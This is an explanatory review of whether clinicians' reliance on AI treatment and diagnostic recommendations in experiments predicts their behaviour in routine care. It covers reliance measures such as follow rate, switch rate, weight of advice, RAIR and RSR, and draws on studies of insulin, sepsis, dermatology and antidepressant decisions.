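# Does Clinicians' Reliance on AI in Trials Predict Their Performance in Routine Care?

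## What does it mean for a clinician to rely on an AI recommendation?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient. Some of it uses artificial intelligence (AI) to recommend treatment, such as a drug or a dose. The clinician usually still makes the decision, so the patient's outcome depends on both the quality of the advice and the clinician's response to it. Makers and academic researchers often study that response before hospitals adopt a tool, using written cases, mannequins or stored images in place of patients. It is unclear how well those experiments predict clinicians' response to the same tool on an ordinary ward.

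Insulin dosing is a typical case. Hospital patients with type 2 diabetes often need insulin, and a doctor adjusts the dose as new blood glucose readings come in. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that uses the patient's record to recommend the next doses. If the system recommends 12 units before breakfast and the doctor had 10 in mind, she can prescribe 12, settle on 11, or stay with 10. In a bedside study of 20 patients, endocrinologists who had already worked with the system for at least two weeks adopted 77.5% of its regimens. In a later trial with 16 patients, physicians adopted 90.2% of its recommendations.

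Both percentages are follow rates, meaning the share of AI recommendations that the clinician's final decision matches. A follow rate is easy to count, but it doesn't distinguish a doctor who changed her mind and prescribed the recommended 12 units from one who was about to prescribe 12 anyway. Reliance means letting the recommendation determine or change one's own decision, and only the first doctor has clearly done that. *Assessing physicians' agreement and the completeness of the decision aid 'arriba Diabetes'*, a study of a diabetes decision aid in general practice, has the same problem. Doctors judged the software's recommendation appropriate in 87% of consultations, but that high level of agreement doesn't show whether the software altered anyone's treatment.

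To detect reliance, researchers need to estimate what the clinician would have done without the AI. One way is to ask for a decision before and after the clinician sees the AI's recommendation. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), eight clinicians chose insulin doses from the patient's information, chose again after seeing the AI's dose, and chose a third time after seeing its explanation. Researchers can then count how often people switch to the AI's answer or measure how far they move towards it, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes. This method is harder to use on a ward, where doctors seldom decide on a dose before seeing the AI's recommendation.

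### Trust, performance and patient outcome

Reliance is behaviour, while trust is an attitude that researchers mostly learn about by asking people. How much people rely on a system can differ from how much they trust it, because workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also affect what they do. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) makes this point about AI systems that explain their output.

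Doctors' stated views of AI can be a poor guide to how closely they follow its advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The enthusiasm for AI that the doctors reported beforehand had no significant association with how close their doses came to the AI's. Their ratings of the AI's explanations also did not match how closely they followed the accompanying advice. Interviews have a similar weakness. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), most of the German general practice trainees insisted that the decision remained theirs, and one ruled out ever simply adopting an AI answer, but three trainees recalled cases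 in which AI output had come close to swaying them strongly.

Performance, as distinct from reliance, is whether the decision was right. Patient outcome is what then happened to the patient, which also depends on the illness, the nursing and luck. Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, ran a randomised trial in which physicians widely accepted an AI system's insulin doses. A later review, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026), reports that patients in the AI group spent 76.4% of the time within the target glucose range, against 73.6% for patients whose doses senior endocrinologists adjusted. The data were compatible with the AI group doing anywhere from 2.7 points worse to 8 points better, which met the trial's preset test for being no worse. High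 acceptance went with good glucose control here because the doses were good, and the same acceptance of poor doses would have harmed patients.

### Overreliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Overreliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Appropriate reliance requires a clinician to tell good advice from bad and act accordingly. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a high rate of following advice does not establish appropriate reliance. If a system is nearly always correct, a person who accepts all its advice will do well without judging any of it. Their review found 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them used novices, which is a reason for caution in applying these ideas to medicine.

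*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) defines over-reliance somewhat differently, as following AI advice that is worse than the answer the user would have reached alone. Suppose the doctor has 10 units in mind, the AI recommends 12, and the best dose is 14. If she follows the AI, she over-relies by the strict definition because 12 is wrong, but not by this comparative definition, because 12 is better than her own answer. The two definitions rarely conflict for yes-or-no diagnoses, but they easily can for doses.

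The tendency to overrely on automation is usually called automation bias. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, first described it in aviation, and others later documented it in clinical decision support. A related problem, complacency, is the failure to monitor an automated system. Researchers had typically treated the two separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, proposed a single account of both based on attention. They found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. If that holds for doctors, an experiment in which they see one case at a time in a quiet room removes a condition that produces complacency.

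Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) systematically reviewed the medical evidence in *Automation bias*. Most studies found that decision support improved overall performance, but they often overlooked the new errors it introduced. In prescribing, these errors take two forms. A doctor can act on a false alert (an error of commission) or miss a dangerous prescription because no alert appeared (an error of omission). Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) examined both in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. Follow rates capture only errors of commission, because without an alert there is no recommendation to follow.

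Much of this work predates large language models (LLMs), the AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that their fluent, confident prose makes automation bias more likely, but the studies it covers did not test this directly.

### Why treatment advice is hard to score

All these definitions need someone to judge which advice was wrong. In image reading that is often feasible, because a biopsy or later follow-up can settle whether a scan showed cancer. It is harder with treatment, because the best choice for the same finding can depend on the patient. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, give the example of a two-centimetre lung nodule that doctors find by chance in a hospital patient. Immediate biopsy may be best for someone unlikely to come back. A patient who dreads invasive procedures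 might have a PET scan as an outpatient instead, and repeat imaging could be enough for one with a short life expectancy.

Goh and colleagues dealt with this by having five experts per case agree on a scoring scheme that gave points for every reasonable answer. Physicians who could use GPT-4, an LLM from 2023 that newer models have since overtaken, scored 43.0% on average, against 35.7% for those with conventional resources only. These scores are percentages of all the points available, with no threshold for good care, so 43% is neither a failing mark nor the share of decisions that were correct. The scheme did not deduct points for wrong answers, so physicians with GPT-4 may have gained points simply by writing more.

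Scoring a dose still requires a reference, even though a dose is a number. Wang and colleagues used the dose that an expert panel agreed on. Senior physicians missed it by 0.95 units on average, the AI by 1.18 and junior physicians by 1.46. These figures measure distance from expert opinion, but a patient's glucose might have responded equally well to several of the doses.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, note that the best doses for an individual patient with sepsis remain unknown, so they classed advice as unsafe only when it was an extreme overdose or underdose. This choice is sensible, but it means their experiment can show only whether doctors catch gross errors, not whether they catch plausible but slightly harmful recommendations, which are probably more common in practice. Because the best dose is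 unknown, whether a doctor follows or rejects an AI's treatment advice does not necessarily show whether the decision was right.

### Kinds of study

Researchers observe clinicians using AI in settings that range from a web page to a working hospital. The table lists these settings in rough order, starting with the furthest from practice and ending with the closest.

| Kind of study | What clinicians face | What researchers can observe | What they cannot observe |
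|---|---|---|---|
| Vignette study | Written cases, with no real patient affected | Decisions with and without advice on identical cases | Response to a patient who changes over time |
| Physical simulation | A mannequin, monitors and staff playing roles | Also gaze, conversation and requests for help | Behaviour when a patient could come to harm |
| Reader study | Stored images, with and without AI | Accuracy against a known diagnosis | Treatment choices and their consequences |
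| Shadow mode | Normal work, while the AI runs on their patients with its output hidden | The AI's accuracy on current patients | Any response to the advice |
| Pragmatic trial | Normal work, in a randomised trial with few added controls | Decisions and outcomes against a comparison group | Usually, what each clinician would have decided alone |
| Observation of routine use | Normal work with the tool | Follow rates over months or years | What would have happened without the tool |

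The main advantage of vignettes is control. Nagendran and colleagues could show different doctors the same patient with different kinds of advice, which would not be possible on a ward. They acknowledge that they could not observe doctors reassessing a patient and learning whether a treatment was working. Vignettes can also replace images with text. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a diagnostic study in breast imaging, gave doctors written descriptions of scan findings, so it tested their judgement of those descriptions rather than their reading of the images.

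Festor and colleagues added some of the missing realism by using a mock intensive care unit. Thirty-eight doctors each examined six simulated patients, with a researcher playing the nurse. The team recorded the doctors' doses before and after the AI's advice and noted who wanted a senior opinion. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the doctors looked, but produced usable data for only 19 of them. The setting was still not fully realistic, because two of the six recommendations were unsafe and the doctors were under no time pressure. Simulation is also often used in regulators' human-factors validation, which tests whether users can operate a finished device without dangerous errors.

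Reader studies also have unusual error rates. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the supposed AI was wrong on 12 of the last 40 images. A hospital would be unlikely to keep a tool that was wrong so often, and radiologists who saw so many errors in routine care might well stop relying on it.

Shadow mode tests a model on real, current patients, so it is good at exposing a weak one. In *The silent trial* (2022), researchers tested a model for detecting a kidney obstruction in infants. Its score on a standard accuracy scale, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50. The infants' ages and the image format had changed, among other things, and after corrections the score recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91. But clinicians don't see the model's output in shadow mode, so it can't show how they rely on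 it. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) lists the absence of automation bias among the safety benefits of hiding the output, but hiding it also meant the study could not measure that bias. Even a modest vignette study therefore provides more evidence about reliance than the most careful shadow deployment.

Live trials include the clinician's response to the AI, but often measure it only indirectly. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) looked for signs that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments by testing whether a classifier could distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The classifier did little better than chance, which is decent evidence against wholesale copying, but a handful of doctors who relied heavily on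 the chatbot could still have gone undetected.

### Three meanings of "predict"

The claim that a trial predicts everyday behaviour can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The simplest assumption is that doctors follow AI recommendations as often in routine care as they do in trials. If they accept 70% of recommendations in an experiment, they would accept about 70% on the ward. Wang and colleagues' figures give some reason for doubt, since the rate differed by almost 13 percentage points between two small studies of the same system, even though both were research rather than routine care.

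A weaker claim is that rank order carries over from the experiment to routine care. Doctors may follow the AI more or less often overall, but those who followed it most in the experiment still follow it most at work, or the screen design that led doctors to accept more recommendations in testing also does so in routine use. That would be enough for a manufacturer to choose between two designs, or for a hospital to decide whom to train. Checking it requires data on the same clinicians, or the same designs, in both settings.

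The hardest claim to support is that a trial predicts performance or patient outcomes. Even a perfect prediction of the follow rate would not be enough, because the value of following advice depends on how good the advice is for the patients being treated. Festor and colleagues cite an alert for acute kidney injury that did well on past data but worsened outcomes in real use. It also matters which recommendations clinicians reject. Doctors might follow 80% of recommendations both in a trial and on the ward, but reject mostly bad advice in the trial and mostly good advice on a busy night shift. Patients on the ward would then do worse even though the follow rate was the same.

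## How is reliance measured, and what does it say about performance?

As a formula, the follow rate is:

Follow rate = final decisions that match the AI's recommendation ÷ all decisions made with a recommendation

How often doctors follow an AI's recommendations doesn't by itself determine how many of their decisions are right. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) calculated the possible range for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose an AI makes ten recommendations, seven of them right, and a doctor follows seven. If she follows the seven right ones and overrides the rest, all ten of her decisions are right. If she instead overrides three right recommendations and follows the three wrong ones, only four decisions are right. More accurate AI narrows the range. If 90% of recommendations are right and the doctor follows 90% of them, between 80% and 100% of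 her decisions are right.

A high follow rate may also mean only that clinicians already agreed with the AI. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with AI advice that the researchers had made wrong for five of the images. If each answer counts simply as right or wrong, the final answers matched the AI in 3,611 of 5,352 decisions, a follow rate of 67%. But 64% of the first answers already matched the advice, so the follow rate would have been nearly the same if every dermatologist had ignored it.

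The switch rate removes this agreement by leaving out the cases where clinician and AI agreed from the start:

Switch rate = decisions changed to the AI's answer ÷ decisions where the clinician first disagreed with the AI

Küper and colleagues' dermatologists had a switch rate of 11% (221 of 1,953 initial disagreements). *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) treats switching as the stricter measure because it takes a deliberate act. The denominator varies between papers, so anyone comparing switch rates needs to check it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also divides by initial disagreements, while Raees and Papangelis describe the switch fraction as a share of all decisions, which would make the dermatologists' rate 4%. The switch rate also mixes good changes with bad ones. Of the dermatologists' 221 switches, 139 were to right answers and 82 to wrong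 ones.

### Weight of advice

A doctor choosing a dose can move part of the way towards the AI's recommendation, which a switch rate can't capture. Researchers use the weight of advice instead:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A doctor who planned to prescribe 10 units of insulin, saw a recommendation of 12 and prescribed 11 moved halfway towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she kept her original dose, and 1 means she adopted the recommendation in full. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, studies of advice-taking typically report an average weight of about 0.3. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets and found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description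 suggested low quality and 48% when it suggested high quality.

Clinicians can give the same advice different weight depending on its stated source. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, Bruun, White and colleagues (2022) asked 283 palliative care clinicians to estimate whether patients with advanced cancer would survive two more weeks. All the clinicians received the same advice, but the researchers told half that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from a colleague in another profession. The average weight was 0.44 in the algorithm group and 0.31 in the colleague group.

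A mean of 0.5 could come from doctors who all move halfway to the recommendation, or from a group in which half adopt it and half ignore it. For insulin, those are different patterns of prescribing. The ratio is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, so Bruun and colleagues dropped those cases. It becomes unstable when the two are close, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out. A doctor who starts at 11, sees 12 and settles on 13 has a weight of 2. Bruun and colleagues capped such values at 1.

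Measured reliance can also depend on the choice of cases. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes early research in which people gave less weight to advice the further it was from their own estimate. If doctors do the same, average reliance would be lower in an experiment full of surprising recommendations than on a ward where the AI mostly suggests small adjustments, even with the same doctors and tool.

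### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

None of these measures depends on whether the advice was right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair that does:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the clinician was first wrong and the AI right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases where the clinician was first right and the AI wrong

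RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 100%, and higher is better. They leave out cases where the AI confirms the person's first answer, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. Some researchers report the failures instead. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks at cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI and defines over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations that people switch to. For yes-or-no decisions, this is 100% minus RSR. Under-reliance is likewise 100% minus RAIR.

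The two rates are informative only when read together. A doctor who always switches has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, and one who never switches has the reverse. A doctor who switches at random in 30% of disagreements would have a RAIR of about 30% and an RSR of about 70%. The measure of how well doctors tell good advice from bad is therefore how much more often they switch when the AI is right than when it is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates the loss caused by relying too much or too little overall from the loss caused by failing to distinguish good advice from bad.

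Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows how weak that ability can be. They asked 200 online workers to spot fake hotel reviews, with advice that was wrong half the time. Participants who saw the advice without an explanation had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%, almost exactly what random switching would produce. Their accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9%, which was not a statistically significant change.

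*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found somewhat better discrimination between correct and incorrect advice across ten datasets, four of them from medical diagnosis. People adopted correct opposing advice 34% of the time and resisted incorrect advice 80% of the time. Because the AI was right in 77% of cases, most of the accuracy they lost came from ignoring correct advice.

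### Forty-six physicians and a citing LLM

The most detailed recent evidence from doctors is *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026). Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA, an LLM system that looks up passages in dermatology guidelines and a textbook and cites them in its answers. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, mostly on diagnosis and treatment. For each question, the physician answered alone, saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their original choice. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

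Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Across 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) was 64.3% (110 of 171), and relative self-reliance (RSR) was 64.6% (31 of 48).

| Study | People and task | Switched when the AI was right (RAIR) | Switched when the AI was wrong (100% − RSR) |
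|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, no explanation | Online workers, fake reviews | 29.6% | 28.1% |
| Küper and colleagues | Dermatologists, skin images | 10.0% | 14.4% |
| Berger and colleagues | Mixed, ten datasets | 34% | 20% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Physicians, dermatology questions | 64.3% | 35.4% |

Chanda and colleagues' physicians switched far more readily than Küper and colleagues' dermatologists and were also better at choosing when to switch. The tasks were very different, so this comparison can't show that LLMs themselves caused the gap. A written answer with sources gives a doctor more to check than a number beside a photograph. Küper and colleagues' result also depends on the measure. Their dermatologists switched slightly more often to wrong advice than to right advice, but by weight of advice they relied slightly more on the right advice. This is probably because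 weight of advice also counts small shifts that don't change the answer.

Chanda and colleagues place the 46 physicians who used CORA in the "appropriate-reliance quadrant" because both rates were above one half. Schemmer and colleagues set a harder test, under which reliance is appropriate only if the person with the AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The physicians did not meet this test. They were right in 82.6% of the 736 decisions, while the counts imply that CORA was right in 644 (87.5%), so they would have done better by accepting every answer it gave.

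The citations had a mixed effect. RAIR was 76.9% (93 of 121) when physicians judged that at least one citation supported CORA's answer, and 34.0% (17 of 50) when they judged that none did. RSR was lower with a supporting citation (34.8%, 8 of 23) than without one (92.0%, 23 of 25). Physicians who were initially right thus abandoned their answer about two times in three when CORA was wrong but a citation seemed to support it.

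Accepting a supported answer was reasonable, because CORA was right in 121 of those 144 disagreements. But the apparent support seems to have affected how readily physicians switched more than how well they chose. With it, they switched 77% of the time when CORA was right and 65% when it was wrong. Without it, they switched 34% and 8% of the time, respectively.

The numbers in this part of the study are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from 17% to 53%. The physicians rated the citations after seeing the answer, so those whom CORA had already persuaded may have rated its sources generously. Only an experiment that assigned good and bad citations at random could show that the citations caused the switching. The overall gain in accuracy is also uncertain, because no comparison group took a second look without CORA.

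### From reliance to accuracy

RAIR and RSR can be combined with the accuracy of clinician and AI to give the accuracy of the final decisions. Before the clinician sees the advice, every case is one of four types: both are right, both are wrong, only the AI is right, or only the clinician is right. Suppose that clinicians keep any right answer that the AI confirms, and that errors they share with the AI stay uncorrected. Cases where both are right then end right, and cases where both are wrong end wrong. Where only the AI is right, the share that ends right is RAIR. Where only the clinician is right, it is RSR. Adding these up gives:

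Accuracy with AI = P(both right) + P(AI right, clinician wrong) × RAIR + P(AI wrong, clinician right) × RSR

P stands for the share of all cases. Chanda and colleagues' counts can be used to check the two assumptions. The physician and CORA were both right in 473 decisions, so the formula gives 473 + 110 + 31 = 614 right answers out of 736, or 83.4%. The observed figure was 82.6%, because physicians dropped six right answers even though CORA agreed with them. In the 44 decisions where both were wrong, no physician found the right answer afterwards. In Küper and colleagues' data, only nine of 5,352 decisions broke either assumption.

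In this invented example, clinicians are 70% accurate alone, their errors are independent of the AI's, and RAIR and RSR are both 0.64, close to the rates in the CORA study. Only the AI's accuracy changes from row to row.

| AI accuracy | Both right | AI right, clinician wrong × 0.64 | AI wrong, clinician right × 0.64 | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63.0% | 17.3% | 4.5% | 84.8% |
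| 70% | 49.0% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 75.9% |
| 50% | 35.0% | 9.6% | 22.4% | 67.0% |

(The middle row doesn't quite add up because of rounding.) With the best AI, the clinicians gain almost 15 points. With the worst, they do 3 points worse than with no AI, although they respond to right and wrong advice at the same rates. They break even when the AI is about 57% accurate, where the errors they correct equal the right answers they give up. Better clinicians need a better AI to break even, because they have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose. At the same rates, clinicians who are 90% accurate alone need an AI that is about 84% accurate.

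The follow rate also changes. For yes-or-no decisions, it falls from 86% with the best AI to 72% with the worst, only because a worse AI disagrees with clinicians more often. A hospital that saw this drop might conclude that its doctors had become more sceptical, even though their reliance had not changed.

Clinicians who rarely switch to the AI's answer can still lose accuracy with a poor AI. With rates like those of Küper and colleagues' dermatologists (RAIR 0.10, RSR 0.86), the same 70%-accurate clinicians would reach only 71.7% with the best AI and would fall to 66.6% with the worst. When they disagree with a poor AI, their initial answer is usually right, so even occasional switching loses more correct answers than it gains.

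The weakest part of the example is the assumption that clinicians' and AI errors are independent. If both are 70% accurate and are wrong on exactly the same cases, one is never right when the other is wrong, so accuracy stays at 70% instead of rising to 75.9%. Real errors probably overlap to some extent. CORA and the physicians were both wrong in 44 decisions, compared with about 27 expected if their errors were independent. The formula also counts every error equally, although in treatment a missed overdose matters far more than a slightly low dose.

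### When the AI's accuracy changes

A trial can therefore measure RAIR and RSR correctly and still mispredict performance if the AI's accuracy differs between the trial and routine care. Accuracy can change because the hospital's patients differ from the trial's, for instance if the disease is rarer among them, or because the maker replaces the underlying model. Chanda and colleagues' physicians used a version of CORA built on Llama-4 Scout, a 2025 model that newer models outperform. With GPT-5, CORA answered 93.0% of 2,207 benchmark questions correctly, which suggests that an upgrade alone could improve physicians' results.

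The two rates may also change. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work in which people soon relied too much on a highly accurate automated aid and too little on a poor one. But people may not recognize an AI's quality on their own. In a lie-detection experiment, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants who knew nothing about the AI's quality switched to its answer equally often whether it was good, middling or poor. Those who learned its quality switched less to the middling and poor versions. If doctors behave similarly and no one tells them that a tool has become less accurate, it could keep much of its influence.

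RAIR and RSR are hard to track on a ward because clinicians seldom settle on an answer before they see the AI's. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave a first answer before seeing the AI's. Schoeffer and colleagues note that adding this step could change behaviour, since people may stick to an answer once they have given it. Raees and Papangelis also found little research on how reliance develops as people keep using a system.

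## How often do clinicians follow AI treatment suggestions in experiments?

Few treatment experiments report how often clinicians followed the AI's suggestions. Researchers more often measure how much the AI's suggestion shifted the dose, whether doctors would have stopped the AI's dose, or how well the final plan scored against expert opinion. Much of the detailed work concerns sepsis, where an intensive care clinician has to decide how much fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give. Because the best doses are unknown, these experiments mainly measure the AI's influence, not whether clinicians were right to accept it.

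### Sepsis doses on a screen

Nagendran and colleagues tested the AI Clinician, a system that learned dosing from the records of about 17,000 patients with sepsis. In the experiment, 86 doctors chose fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour under four conditions. In the first, they saw only the patient's data. In the others, they also saw a chart of the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation listing the five patient characteristics that counted most in its assessment. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare the doses chosen for each patient across conditions.

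Doctors who saw the AI's advice chose fluid doses that differed from those of unadvised doctors by an average of 90 ml an hour. The difference was 85 ml an hour when the advice came with an explanation, and 70 ml an hour when doctors saw a chart of other doctors' doses instead. Vasopressor doses differed by 0.05, 0.05 and 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute in the same three conditions. Only the two AI conditions differed significantly from no advice, and explaining the advice did not measurably increase its influence.

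The 90 ml probably overstates how much the AI changed doctors' doses. The researchers counted a difference in either direction as positive, so even two groups of doctors given no advice would have shown some difference. The 70 ml in the peer condition was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The experiment also doesn't show that doctors prefer an AI's advice to a colleague's, because the peer chart showed a range of real doses that differed in size from the AI's single recommendation.

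AI advice also changed how much doctors' prescriptions varied. They varied more when the AI recommended a higher dose than doctors typically gave without advice, and less when it recommended a lower one. Perhaps only some doctors were willing to prescribe the higher dose. A hospital that buys such a tool to make prescribing more uniform could make it less uniform when the AI recommends higher doses than usual.

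### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

Festor and colleagues ran a mock intensive care unit at Imperial College London. They wrote the AI's advice themselves and made 76 of the 228 recommendations extreme overdoses or underdoses. After choosing a final dose, each doctor said whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. Doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. These figures differ from rejection rates because a doctor could disagree with a dose but still think it harmless enough to let through.

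According to the paper's abstract, doctors rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. But the 92% includes cases where doctors only asked for a senior opinion and did not stop the dose, while the 29% counts only stops. Doctors also asked for a senior opinion after 36% of safe recommendations, so it is fairer to compare stops alone, which were 83% for unsafe recommendations and 29% for safe ones. In about six of the 76 unsafe cases, the doctor neither stopped the extreme dose nor asked for help.

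Doctors who stopped the AI's dose did not necessarily ignore it. After seeing the advice, doctors changed at least one of their own doses in 46% of cases, and the weight they gave it did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. A similar weight could produce a bigger change after unsafe advice, because the unsafe doses were so far from normal practice. Vasopressor doses changed by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for a second opinion, which is somewhat reassuring because a senior colleague on a real ward might then have corrected the dose.

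The researcher playing the nurse also tried to persuade each doctor to change their decision in one of the two unsafe cases, using up to three scripted arguments. This changed the decision in about 5% of cases. Two doctors, both junior, went from stopping an unsafe recommendation to accepting it.

The 83% may be higher than the rate in a hospital. The researchers told doctors beforehand that nobody had yet tested the AI on new patients, and asked them directly whether they would stop each dose. A busy doctor on a ward gets no such prompt. The AI's errors were also glaring. By contrast, Nagendran and colleagues cite a diagnostic study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

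Some hope that a doctor who sees a strange AI recommendation will read the explanation and find the mistake. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) examined this using data from the 19 doctors in the simulation whose eye-tracking data were usable. The doctors fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. Most of the extra fixations were on the recommended dose. Each of the four explanations on the screen drew an average of 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference that was not significant.

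That is a rise of a quarter, though, and the sample was too small to establish whether it was real. The doctors did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor significantly more after unsafe advice either. They may not have needed to, since an intensive care doctor can recognise a huge overdose without reading why the AI recommended it. This experiment could not show whether explanations help with subtler errors.

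### Accepting part of the advice

A treatment recommendation often has several parts, and clinicians can accept some and reject others. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients from real hospital records. The clinicians treated the first patient without AI and the other three with advice from a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician. For each patient, they chose whether to raise, lower or maintain the doses of fluid and vasopressor.

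Their decisions matched both parts of the AI's advice about 42% of the time. Decisions made without the advice matched it 33% of the time, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway. In two of the four cases, most of the senior doctors who decided without AI chose exactly what the AI recommended. Based on the published figures, about 24 of the roughly 30 full matches occurred in those two cases.

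The recordings show the AI's influence more clearly. The researchers coded 45 of the 72 decisions made with advice as unaffected by the AI, 12 (17%) as changed fully to its recommendation, and the other 15 as adopting part of it. One clinician accepted the advice to start a vasopressor, noticed that the patient had received no fluid, and added some. Another thought the vasopressor was reasonable but wanted to try fluids first and wait a couple of hours.

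Twelve of the 24 clinicians negotiated in this way. Seven never let the AI affect a decision, three either accepted all of the advice or ignored it depending on how sure they were, and two always accepted at least part of it. A follow rate that includes only full matches would count most of the negotiated decisions as rejections, even though the advice had changed the treatment.

Clinicians had some good reasons not to follow the AI. One of its standard fluid doses was 75 ml over four hours, and one participant said they had never ordered so little. Eleven clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside, such as whether raising the patient's legs changed blood pressure, which they could not get on a video call. The researchers had also picked moments when the AI's suggestion differed from what doctors had usually done for similar patients, so clinicians might well follow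 the AI more often across an ordinary run of cases.

### Does the advice improve the treatment?

Antidepressant choices are easier to score than sepsis doses, at least against expert opinion. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues gave 220 US clinicians, most of them in psychiatry, written cases of depression. Five specialists had rated 24 antidepressants for each case as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice. Each clinician chose treatments for five cases alone and for 12 with a simulated AI recommendation, which was right in eight cases and wrong in four.

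Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without advice, 0.384 with correct advice and 0.299 with wrong advice. Only the harm from wrong advice was statistically significant. Wrong advice lowered scores about twice as much per case as correct advice raised them, but it was half as common, so clinicians scored about the same overall with the AI (0.356) as without it. They would have scored 0.667 by always taking the AI's first choice.

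By that standard, the clinicians relied on the AI too little when it was right and too much when it was wrong, a pattern that makes an assistant useless even when it is much more accurate than its users. Because the experiment has a no-advice baseline, which many others lack, it is good evidence that wrong treatment advice can leave clinicians worse off than no advice.

In this study, clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, against 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. Careless answers, rather than scepticism about AI, may partly explain the 5% rate. Picking at random among 24 antidepressants would match the recommendation about 4% of the time, and clinicians who reported more familiarity also made less accurate choices. The researchers recruited through social media over two days and offered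 a $20 gift card, which may have attracted careless respondents.

For LLMs, the main evidence on treatment comes from Goh and colleagues. They gave 92 physicians an hour to write management plans for up to five cases, and half of the physicians used GPT-4. The GPT-4 group scored 6.5 percentage points higher than the other group after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, almost the same as the physicians who used it, who scored 43.0%.

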